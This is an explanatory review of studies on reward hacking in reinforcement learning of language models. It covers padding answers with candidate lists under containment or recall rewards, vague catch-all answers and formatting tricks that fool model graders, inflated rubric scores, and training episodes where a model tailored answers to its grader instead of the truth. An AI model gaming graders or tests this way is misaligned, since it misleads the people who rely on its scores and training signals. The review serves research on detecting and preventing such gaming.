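Containment match rewards listing several candidate answers, and token F1 sometimes does, but models don't always learn to do this in training. The best evidence comes from researchers who trained the same model on different rewards and compared the results. Most of them used search agents, which look things up before giving a short final answer.

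Most of the studies measured or noticed answer length, but few looked for lists of candidate answers. Their reports often don't distinguish harmless extra detail from rival answers, both of which make an answer longer.

### Three rewards on one model

In March 2025, Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using exact match, containment match and token F1 in turn as the reward. They scored each trained model by all three rules on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and Bamboogle, three benchmarks whose questions require several facts. The last column of the table is the containment score minus the exact score.

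| Benchmark | Training reward | Exact match | Containment match | Token F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 55.0 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 7.0 |
| HotpotQA | Containment match | 53.4 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA | Token F1 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 71.9 | 7.4 |
| 2Wiki | Exact match | 29.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 2Wiki | Containment match | 51.8 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 7.4 |
| 2Wiki | Token F1 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 8.2 |
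| Bamboogle | Exact match | 24.8 | 28.0 | 33.2 | 3.2 |
| Bamboogle | Containment match | 46.4 | 54.4 | 59.0 | 8.0 |
| Bamboogle | Token F1 | 45.6 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 7.2 |

The gap is the percentage of questions on which the answer contained the reference plus something else, so it is a rough sign of padding. On HotpotQA, the gap is clearly largest after containment training. The other benchmarks don't show this pattern. On 2Wiki, the gap is slightly larger after F1 training, and on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, the difference between containment and F1 training is one question.

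A model that finds the reference answer more often has more chances to add something to it. Dividing the gap by the containment score adjusts for this. On HotpotQA, 18% of the answers that contained the reference also contained something else after containment training, compared with 11% after training on F1 or exact match. On Bamboogle, the figures are 15% for containment, 14% for F1 and 11% for exact match, so the small gap for exact match there mostly reflects low accuracy.

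The HotpotQA result is suggestive but not strong evidence of padding. The exact-match and containment scores are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 questions. If so, the containment-trained model added text to the reference answer on 58 questions and the F1-trained model did so on 37. That difference is a little over two standard errors, and there is only one result for each reward. These counts also include harmless additions, such as the "in" of "in 1812", so they don't distinguish lists of candidate answers from ordinary wordiness.

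Song and colleagues also report that containment training often led to long responses that surrounded the correct answer with extraneous information. They don't give a rate, but the problem doesn't look severe in the table. On HotpotQA, 82% of the containment-trained model's answers that contained the reference answer matched it exactly.

The remark may describe runs earlier than those in the table, because it appears in a list of problems that led the researchers to tighten their format rules. The tightened rules allow only a short final answer between the answer tags. A response that breaks them loses 2 points, while a correct answer earns only 1. If the runs in the table used these rules, much of the padding may have disappeared before the final test.

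Two months later, Song and colleagues reported the same behavior in a follow-up, R1-Searcher++. They wrote that models "easily hack" the containment reward by giving longer answers, so they counted any answer of more than ten words as wrong. Like the earlier paper, R1-Searcher++ doesn't report how often models did this.

### The puzzle of exact match

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained search agents using a language model in place of the search engine. They report that in preliminary runs an exact-match reward often led to "excessively long answers", which they interpret as an attempt to include the correct answer. They therefore switched to token F1.

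Strict exact match can't reward padding, because an answer that contains the reference plus other text scores 0. Sun and colleagues define exact match this way for their final tests, but they don't define the rule for the preliminary reward, which is where they report the problem.

The simplest explanation is that the preliminary reward actually checked whether an answer contained the reference string. Another is that the answers grew longer for an unrelated reason and the researchers inferred the wrong cause. A strict reward gives a policy little to learn from when nearly every attempt scores 0, so the length of its answers could drift even if the reward didn't favor longer ones.

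Direct comparisons make it unlikely that strict exact match encourages long answers. Of the three rewards Song and colleagues tested, it produced the shortest responses, although their length measure apparently includes the reasoning and searches as well as the answer. A later study measured the answers themselves and also found them shorter under exact match than under F1. The ZeroSearch report is therefore best treated as a possible second case of padding under containment match, not as evidence that exact match encourages padding.

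### Token F1 and slightly longer answers

In that later study, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) retrained a search agent called Search-R1 under controlled conditions. They used Qwen2.5 models of two sizes and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. The table gives answer lengths during the first 250 training steps, when training was still stable, and final scores averaged over seven benchmarks.

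| Training reward | Mean answer length | 90th percentile | Exact match, 7B | F1, 7B | Exact match, 3B | F1, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2.42 | 3.0 | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Token F1 | 2.85 | 4.0 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Token F1 with penalties | – | – | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Xu and colleagues found that answers were slightly longer under F1, by 18% on average. They don't give the unit of length, which is presumably words or tokens. If all the extra length came from second candidates as long as the average answer, with no joining word, about 18% of the answers would be two-item lists.

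But F1 can also lengthen an answer without adding a rival candidate. Suppose the question is who was president when Citibank was founded, and the model assigns all its probability to Madison but divides it among three ways the reference might write his name, with 0.4 on "Madison" and 0.3 each on "James Madison" and "President James Madison". Under exact match, "Madison" has the highest expected score, 0.4. Under F1, "Madison" has an expected score of 0.75 and "James Madison" has 0.81, because the two-word answer shares more words with the longest version.

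The F1-trained models also had lower average scores than those trained on exact match, even when scored by F1. Xu and colleagues first attribute this to the longer answers, but their next experiment suggests a different cause. As F1 training broke down, the model increasingly gave no answer, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. The reward did not encourage it to try, because a missing answer and a wrong one both earned 0.

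They then subtracted 0.1 from the reward when the policy gave no answer and another 0.1 when it didn't search. With these penalties, F1 training overtook exact match on both model sizes. The penalties left the F1 part of the reward unchanged, so any incentive to write longer answers remained. Longer answers may still have done some harm, but they can't explain most of F1's original deficit.

The penalties also help explain why Song and colleagues found F1 better than exact match and Xu and colleagues at first found it worse. Song and colleagues' format rules required a final answer, so a model would have lost 2 points for leaving it out. In both studies, F1 did better when failing to answer was penalized. Part of F1's large lead in Song and colleagues' study comes from a weak exact-match run. On 2Wiki, the model trained with the exact-match reward scored 29.0 by exact match and only 30.0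 by F1, so its wrong answers shared almost no words with the references. This looks more like a failed run than the ordinary effect of a strict reward.

The training algorithm may matter too. Sun and colleagues used F1 without a format reward and reported well-formed responses throughout. Their default algorithm was REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO. Xu and colleagues found REINFORCE stable and efficient in its searches, but they tested it with an exact-match reward, so it isn't clear whether it would have prevented the failure to answer under F1.

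The three accounts of answer length are compatible if ZeroSearch's preliminary reward was containment match. In that case, containment match produced the most padding, and token F1 produced slightly longer answers than exact match, but neither of those two produced the very long answers that led the researchers to change their rewards.

### A length penalty that left room for lists

In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) give the most direct report of listing. They trained a 7B Qwen search agent with token recall as the reward, which, like containment match, does not penalize extra words. The policy added a lot of irrelevant information, and its answers became much longer.

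Wu and colleagues then subtracted a length penalty, which starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. The penalty grows by 0.2 with each further doubling, up to a maximum of 0.8. With a one-word reference such as "1812", the policy could name eight years without a penalty, and the penalty for naming sixteen would be only 0.2. The imagined model in the Citibank example would have more than a 0.9 chance of including the right year in an unpenalized list, compared with 0.4 for a single guess.

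Answers became much shorter under this penalty, but Wu and colleagues observed that the policy could still exploit the reward "by employing enumeration". This describes listing candidate answers, not just writing longer ones, and it closely matches what a string-matching reward encourages. However, they don't count the candidates in each answer or say what proportion of answers were lists.

A larger Qwen model judged the quality of answers from policies trained with different rewards. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts scored 34.71 points higher than the recall-trained policy and 19.48 points higher than the one with the length penalty. These leads are probably inflated, because the same judge supplied the reward and the final score. The comparison between the other two policies is fairer, because neither was trained on the judge's verdicts. The length penalty raised the score by about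 15 points, which suggests that much of the loss in quality came from irrelevant text and that shorter lists did less harm.

Token recall is also the main test score in *MaskSearch*. A padded answer would score well on it, so someone who looked only at token recall could mistake padding for progress. Wu and colleagues saw the problem because they also tracked answer length and the judge's verdicts.

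### Credit for mentioning keywords

Rewards that check for keywords have a similar weakness, because a response can mention a word without using it correctly. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewards on models that take images as input. The models had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model refused. An answer-aware version added credit for using words from a reference response. A version with visual evidence also gave credit for naming things in the image from a prepared list, which averaged 19 items. It subtracted points for words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference response.

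The credit for visual evidence rises with the square root of the fraction of items named, so the first item named adds the most. But even the nineteenth adds about 0.02 to the reward, while the length penalty is 0.01 per word. So if the items are single words, the policy gets a higher reward by naming every item, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

Yao and colleagues used a much larger model to judge what share of responses showed reward hacking. For the smallest model they trained, the share was 42.6% with the simplest reward, 25.5% with the answer-aware reward and 27.7% with visual evidence added. The share rose at all four model sizes when visual evidence was added, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. On a test of 320 responses, that is only 7 to 11 more, which could be chance at any one size.

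They attribute the increase to superficial mentions of things in the image. That is plausible given the reward, but they don't report how many items the responses named. The judge's definition of hacking centers on needless refusals and generic answers, so a response could count as hacking without any padding. The large drop from the simplest reward doesn't show that crediting reference words is safe either, because the answer-aware reward also changed the points for refusing, which could account for some of the improvement.

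### Counting items instead of words

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, counted what their model added during training. The model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and any earlier violations. One program computed exactly which features could justify the decision, and another matched phrases in the explanation to find which features the model cited.

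The accurate reward was an F1 score over cited features, with small deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. A recall-only version dropped precision, so citing irrelevant features did not lower the reward. A third reward, for sufficiency, gave credit when the cited features were enough to determine the decision, whatever else the model cited. The table compares averages over the first and last 20 of 150 training steps.

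| Reward | Features cited, start | Features cited, end | Words, start | Words, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, run 1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 65 | 54 |
| Accurate, run 2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 67 | 50 |
| Recall only | 6.1 | 7.4 | 70 | 60 |
| Sufficiency, run 1 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 65 | 57 |
| Sufficiency, run 2 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 68 | 58 |

Models trained on rewards without a precision term gave more citations in fewer words. A developer who monitored only length would have missed the padding, or even concluded that the explanations were becoming more concise. The same could happen with lists of short answers, since "1812, 1811, 1813" is shorter than many sentences that give one year.

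The recall-only comparison is especially useful because that reward differs from the accurate one only in ignoring precision. On requests from programs outside the training set, the recall-only policy scored 0.974 on its own reward, but its score on the accurate reward fell from 0.731 before training to 0.692. Policies trained on the accurate reward averaged 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the recall-only test with different training software and found that citations rose again, by 2.85 features per explanation.

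This kind of padding doesn't always show up in F1. In a test of six models on real access-control policies, a model trained on the sufficiency reward cited nearly all the relevant features, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision was 0.702. It still had the highest average F1, at 0.779, though the differences in F1 between models were within the margin of error.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) found a more extreme case with tool calls, which a model uses to have outside software do part of a chemistry task. One reward gave credit for necessary calls but didn't penalize unnecessary ones. After 100 training steps, a Qwen-2.5-7B model made 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions needed 3.15. About half were repeats, leaving roughly nine different calls per question. In 97% of attempts, the model ran out of calls before giving an answer. Adding a precision term to the reward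 prevented this.

These two studies provide the best counts of padding, but they count reasons and tool calls, not candidate answers. None of the search-agent studies reports how the number of candidates per answer changed during training. A recall-style reward creates the same incentive to pad in all these cases, but the models start from different behavior. The explanations already cited four to six features at the start of training, so the policy could easily produce one with more. A search agent that has to give a short final answer may seldom name two candidates, so training would have few lists to reinforce.

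## Do models trained against language-model graders learn to hedge?

Language-model graders compare meanings instead of strings, so training against one could encourage vague answers as well as lists. The published evidence includes one clear case of vague answers and several of models learning other tricks, but no measurement of how often models hedge.

### "A correct number between 0 and 10"

The clear case is the counting answer in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, from July 2025, which the developers blamed on a poorly designed grader.

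Suppose the reference was "7". A grader that only checks for conflict would find none, because 7 is between 0 and 10. A grader that checks whether the response gives the same information as the reference should reject it, because the response doesn't give a count.

There is also some evidence that the word "correct" could have helped. Lyu and colleagues tested graders on responses that contained no answer, including some that only claimed to be correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted one that began "Correct. This can be proven" on about 90% of problems.

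A catch-all answer like this one also requires no knowledge. A model has to think of plausible years for a particular question to write "1812 or 1811", whereas "a correct number between 0 and 10" fits almost any question about a small number of objects. If a policy counts correctly 60% of the time, the stock phrase gets more reward than counting when the grader accepts it more than 60% of the time.

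The developers give two examples but don't report what share of the policy's answers were catch-alls. The case shows that training can produce such answers, but not how often it does.

In the reward system they later built, the policy has to put its final answer between special markers, and the grader compares only that part with the reference. The policy can still put a vague phrase between the markers. For general questions about images, a language model grades any answer that doesn't exactly match the reference, which would include vague ones. For math problems with numerical answers, a program compares the numbers, so a vague phrase should fail.

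A weak grader can also hurt a model's performance on tasks that it doesn't grade. In another run, the developers trained a model on many kinds of task at once, with a carefully tuned grader for science and math but a poor one for questions about several images. The model learned shortcuts that repeatedly earned undeserved rewards from the poor grader. After step 150, the model's science and math rewards stopped rising and its scores on related benchmarks fell sharply. It is unclear whether the shortcuts involved vague answers.

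### A model that learned formatting

Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played*, from April 2026, describes a model trained against a grader that did have a rule on hedging. Su was training four small models to decline unanswerable questions without losing their other abilities. Su trained each model on four mixtures of tasks, for 16 runs in total. Twelve runs included HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers using the original SimpleQA prompt. A correct answer earned 1, and an incorrect or unattempted answer earned 0.

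In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA and made little progress for about 400 steps. Then its score on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95%. GPT-4o also graded the SimpleQA answers.

Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the trained model's answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. For the base model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. So about 40 of the 47 trained-model answers that GPT-4o accepted lacked the reference. Su describes this sample as cleaner than the training chart but doesn't explain why its 31.3% is so far below the chart's 95%.

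The reference check is also evidence against listing. If the policy had learned to name several candidates, its answers should have contained the reference more often than the base model's, but they contained it slightly less often. It is weaker evidence against catch-all answers, which can cover the reference without stating it.

To check whether the grader's mistakes were random, Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, and 95–97% of individual responses received the same grade every time, so the mistakes were consistent.

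Su found that 59% of the responses on HotpotQA had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a fabricated "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The responses were also much longer and used more bold type and bullet points.

In the last test, a language model added headers and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then graded the new versions. The table shows the percentage it marked correct.

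| Model and test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained model, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Base model, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained model, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Su concludes that GPT-4o favored structured formatting and that the trained model had already learned a style that scored well with GPT-4o. Most of the results fit this explanation. The base model gained 7 to 15 points from reformatting, while the trained model lost points in three of its four comparisons. But the trained model gained 10 points in the fourth, almost as much as the base model did.

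GPT-4o and GPT-5 may also have corrected some wrong answers while reformatting them, since both are much more accurate on factual questions than Qwen3-4B. That would explain why GPT-5's versions of the base model's answers scored higher than GPT-4o's. Repeating the reference check on the rewritten answers would show whether this happened, but Su doesn't report doing so.

Even if formatting caused all of the base model's gain, that model reached only 20% on SimpleQA, compared with 31.3% for the trained model. The invented context sections may explain some of the difference, since they add false support for an answer as well as structure.

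Only one of the 16 runs did this, and it was among the 12 that used the SimpleQA prompt as a training grader. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 40%. The prompt's rule against lists that don't commit to an answer may have kept the policy from learning to list, but a single case can't establish that.

### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Some questions, such as a medical question that calls for several paragraphs of advice, have no single reference answer. For these, developers can give the grader a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model is trained with rubric scores as its reward.

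Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions. A language model decided which criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This reward is a form of recall, so an extra claim lowers it only if one of the criteria rules that claim out.

For each subject, the researchers did one training run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies assessed the same responses but were not used in training. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three outside models rejected.

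With the weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. These figures are probably underestimates, because a criterion counts only if all three outside models reject it.

Some of the graders' mistakes would also help vague answers. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the graders were wrong in 53,447 cases and then sorted the descriptions. In 21% of cases, the grader checked only that the response was on the right topic. In another 18%, it inferred a claim the response never made. The mix of mistakes was similar for both graders, though the weak one made about seven times as many.

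A better grader solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three outside models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

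Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are partly to blame. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that require the grader to verify a fact or check that something is absent carried 8.6% of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

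The incentive is similar to the one containment match creates, because adding material can raise the reward and mistakes lower it only a little. However, the extra claims weren't necessarily rival answers. A response that names five side effects of a drug may mean that all five occur, whereas "1812 or 1811" offers two years of which at most one is right.

The evidence for this explanation is also only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the balance of the criteria to see whether the responses would change too, and they ran the training only once for each combination of subject and grader.

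### Reasoning about the grader

Developers can also look for hedging strategies in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent.

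Sometimes, based on its assumptions about the grader, the model gave an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong. This differs from hedging because the model commits to one answer. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that Citibank was founded in 1812 but that the stored reference is probably 1811, a widely copied error. If the grader rejects lists, a plain "1811" has the best chance of credit. A rule against lists therefore doesn't stop a model from giving the answer it expects the grader to accept.

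In another example, an early version of the model had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user, the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date. Anthropic saw no clear instances of such overt reasoning about the grader in the final model, and found that misleading claims about task success were less common than in earlier models.

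A model's written reasoning may not reveal every case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic result, in which a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to exploit it, so the 5% and the 0.1% measure different things.

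Neither figure counts hedged answers. Some people who tried earlier versions of Claude Opus 4.8 complained of excessive hedging, but Anthropic lists this as informal feedback and doesn't connect it to grading. Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review its assessment. According to that review, no evaluation specifically tested for gaming during training, and Anthropic agreed that it would be good to have better measurements.

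Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research developed a more direct test. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about what graders reward. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while the user or developer prefers ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy tends to write the kind of loop that graders reward in its documents, its beliefs about the grader are affecting its behavior.

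They applied the test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The effect of the grader's preference generally grew over the run, while the effect of other preferences changed much less. In a separate example, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

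These experiments covered coding style and honesty but not hedging. The same method could test hedging by training one copy of the model on documents in which graders accept several candidates and users want one answer, and a second copy on documents in which those preferences are reversed. If the first copy listed more candidates than the second, that would be much stronger evidence of strategic hedging than the wording of any single response.

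### Are other exploits easier to learn?

Several models have learned to fool a grader without covering more of the possible answers. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained on search tasks learned to put increasingly complex code in its output, which led a language-model grader to accept wrong results. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy was trained on math problems with R1-Distill-Verifier, a grader that often accepted a lone opening brace as an answer. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts.

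The problem in Su's run appeared around step 400, and the GLM developers saw vague answers after more than 500 iterations. The number of responses per step can differ greatly between projects, but a short trial run could easily end before an exploit appears.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether they could predict which exploit a policy learns first. They scored each kind of response by multiplying how often the starting model produces it by how often the grader accepts it. They then trained a small Qwen model against seven graders in 36 main runs, and an exploit took hold in 12 of them. The first exploit to take hold had the highest score in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

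None of the 14 kinds of exploit the researchers studied involved lists or vague answers. The starting model produced these exploits in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted examples in its earlier training data to make them common enough to study. Their results are good evidence about which exploit a policy comes to favor when several are available, but not about how often it would discover one unaided.

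Before training against a grader, a model probably gives lists and vague answers more often than it gives a lone brace. It has little reason to answer a math problem with a brace, but it may well write "1812 or 1811" when it is unsure. The bigger obstacle to learning to hedge, at least for lists, is how often the grader accepts such answers. As Lyu and colleagues point out, training reinforces a response on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the other responses in its group.

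On the Citibank question, a policy that names a single year, in proportion to its probabilities, is right about 30% of the time. "1812 or 1811" would earn credit only about 7% of the time, by the earlier estimates from Thakur and colleagues' data. "The early nineteenth century" would earn credit at least 59% of the time. Training would therefore make the list less common and the vague answer more common. These rough estimates suggest that vague answers are easier to learn than lists, which is consistent with the case from the GLM developers.

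The question's difficulty also matters. In the main runs, the models learned exploits only on problems that the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This fits the earlier calculation that GRPO reinforces a successful list most on hard questions.

A hedge would also have to work on more than one question to become a general habit. In 814 training runs on short factual questions, Yue and Vance (*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, 2026) found that when a grader wrongly accepted a particular answer, the model mostly learned that answer for that question alone. On the training questions, the grader used in training accepted the model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

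Changes in the form of answers carried over to new questions much more easily. When a grader favored long answers, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with one of the language-model graders, began answering in full sentences and doubled the length of its answers on one set of questions.

Yue and Vance didn't test lists of candidate answers or catch-all answers, but a model can use both on many different questions. If a grader rewarded them often enough, the model would probably also use them on questions outside the training set. Headers and bullet points are even easier to reuse, since the model can add them to any answer without knowing which candidates are plausible or how wide a range to give.

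*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides a training environment in which researchers can build a known bias into a grader and measure how easily a policy discovers and exploits it. They could add one bias toward lists and another toward vague answers, then compare each with a bias toward formatting.

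## How can lists be discouraged without punishing honest uncertainty?

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, such as a request for a "single best guess". Epoch AI added this request to SimpleQA Verified in August 2026, after testing nine instructions and a version with no instruction on all 1,000 questions with 12 models.

Epoch AI introduced the instruction to stop models from declining to answer, not to discourage lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when given only the question, so their accuracy scores partly measured how willing they were to guess. With the instruction, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI doesn't report how many answers named several candidates, with or without the instruction.

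The instruction also removes honest answers of "I don't know". That suits a test of what models know, but such a test can't measure whether a model admits ignorance. In training, the instruction has little effect unless the grader enforces it. If the grader still accepts more than 57% of two-year lists that contain the right year, the policy in the Citibank example earns more reward by ignoring the request for one guess.

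### Grading only the final answer

A grader can enforce the request by ignoring everything except the final answer. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tell a language model to extract the final answer, check whether it means the same thing as the reference, and return "correct" or "wrong". On competition problems with whole-number answers, this grader disagreed with a string-matching program on 0.087% of responses, and the program was right in all of those cases.

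Those responses were ordinary attempts, not answers from a policy trained against the grader. The prompt also includes the reference, so the grader could extract whichever candidate matches it. Developers can prevent this by extracting the answer before the grader receives the reference.

A rule against listing must limit rival answers while still allowing several values that belong to the same answer. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the reference is 1 ± √19 and the response gives the two roots separately. A rule that allowed only one value would reject this response, even though both roots belong to the correct answer.

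Many math prompts ask for the final answer in a box, a piece of markup that a program can find without using a language model. A policy could box several candidates, but graders usually check only the last box. *ARS-VLM* (2026) does this in training and gives a reward of 0 if the response has no complete box. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the last box, and code from Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, instructs a model to extract the final one.

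NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) has two modes. The strict mode grades the last boxed answer in the final 100 characters. The default mode grades the last text labeled "Answer:" in the final 300 characters. It removes spaces, then commas within numbers, so the list "1812, 1811" becomes "18121811" and matches neither number.

If only the last boxed answer is graded, the imagined model has no reason to box both 1811 and 1812, because its expected score is still at most 0.4. Unlike the first-answer rule in quizzes, this rule lets a model correct itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, is stricter. It recommends a fixed place for the answer, and its sample code appears to reject any response that doesn't have exactly one box.

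None of these rules gives credit because any one of several boxes matches. Other tools are harder to classify:

- HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* has an example with several boxed numbers in which the checker ignores them all and takes the unboxed value beside the word "answer".
- Math-Verify, a widely used checking library, tries the last match first and returns the first one it can interpret, according to documentation on Ecosyste.ms. However, Hugging Face's *Releases* also mentions joining several boxed expressions, so the library may treat two boxed years as one combined answer.
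- Fireworks AI's *Math Evaluation* describes a checker that extracts "potential answer values" and compares them with the reference. It doesn't explain what happens when those values disagree, though developers can restrict the checker to boxes.

Developers can test how a checker handles multiple boxed answers by giving it a response with the reference answer in one box and a wrong answer in another, then swapping the order. If both versions earn credit, the checker accepts a match in any box.

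Fixed fields also cause some correct answers to fail. Lyu and colleagues compared a checker that reads only the last box with a blind hand review of 200 responses. The two disagreed on five responses, all of which gave the correct answer outside a box. The sample overrepresented unusual cases, so the estimated agreement across all responses was higher, at 99.7%.

Equivalent answers in different formats are a bigger problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based math checkers often reject them, which hurts training more as the policy improves. The comparison rule also has to fit the task. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* points out that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a math problem but different answers when a model is transcribing text from an image.

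Using a language model for the comparison reduces these false rejections, but lists can become a problem again because a policy can put "1812 or 1811", or a catch-all answer, inside a single box.

A length cap is even weaker. The ten-word limit in R1-Searcher++ allows a list of ten years, and the length penalty in *MaskSearch* allowed eight before it took effect. A cap short enough to prevent a list of years would also reject many correct names and titles.

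### Making extra answers cost something

The commitment rule penalizes honest uncertainty less than most alternatives do, because a response that settles on one answer gets the same score whether or not it mentions a second. With "1812, though possibly 1811", the reader learns that the date is uncertain, but mentioning 1811 doesn't raise the policy's score.

The rule depends on the grader recognizing whether a response commits to an answer. "1811 or 1812, most likely 1812" clearly commits to 1812, but a grader might also read "1812 or 1811" as committing to 1812 because it is listed first. Published tests of the rule don't measure how often graders make this mistake.

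If a grader fails every response that contains a wrong extra answer, it does not have to judge which answer the response commits to. But "1812, though possibly 1811" then always scores 0, because at least one of the dates is wrong. A model trained this way should therefore learn to leave out its second candidate, even when a reader would want to know about it.

A less severe rule is to deduct marks for each extra answer. Suppose a response earns 1 if it includes the reference and loses d for each answer after the first, with negative scores allowed. Adding a candidate with probability p changes the expected score by p − d, so it helps only if p is greater than d. The second candidate can't have a probability above 0.5, because the first is at least as likely. With a deduction of 0.5, listing therefore never raises the expected score on a question with one correct answer. This also holds if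 scores can't fall below zero, because a two-item list then earns at most 0.5 and a longer one earns nothing.

The table gives expected scores for the Citibank question, assuming the graders apply their rules perfectly. For the boxed answer, the first two responses put only "1812" in the box, and the third puts the whole list there.

| Rule | "1812" | "1812, though possibly 1811" | "1812 or 1811" |
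|---|---|---|---|
| Containment match | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exact match on a boxed answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Commitment rule | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fail any wrong extra | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Deduct 0.5 for each extra | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the boxed answer and the commitment rule remove the gain from listing without penalizing the informative second response. But neither rewards that response, so training gives a policy no incentive to mention 1811 when it is unsure or to leave it out when it isn't.

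For questions with several correct answers, deducting marks for wrong items usually makes more sense than failing the whole response, since one mistake in a long list shouldn't erase the credit for the correct items. The size of the deduction also matters, because adding an item that is more likely wrong than right can raise the expected score under set F1, but never under WJEC's one-mark deduction.

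### Changing the grader

With binary grades, a grader can't give partial credit. In Khatore and colleagues' experiments, strategic answers improved their grades more often on the scale from 0 to 1 than with binary grades, although their average grades often fell. But a binary grader still needs a rule for whether a list counts as correct. Containment match, for example, gives binary grades and accepts any list that contains the reference answer.

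A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" can also be based on a graded score. For grading without a reference answer, Zhou and colleagues have a model give scores from 0 to 4, then convert them to "correct" or "incorrect" with a threshold of 2. In their instructions, a 2 means a mix of correct and incorrect information, so an answer like "1812 or 1811" could easily score exactly at the threshold.

A shorter prompt may help small grader models, which agreed less with people when given more instructions in Thakur and colleagues' tests, but it leaves more cases without a clear rule. The best prompt also depends on the grader. Zhou and colleagues compared two templates on a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Switching to their own template, which tells the grader to solve the problem first, raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 59.8% to 73.7% but cut that of Llama-3.1-70B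 from 50.9% to 27.9%. Guessing would get 50%, so many of Llama's outputs probably weren't usable verdicts. A developer who shortens a prompt or adds a rule about lists needs to retest it with the grader that will use it.

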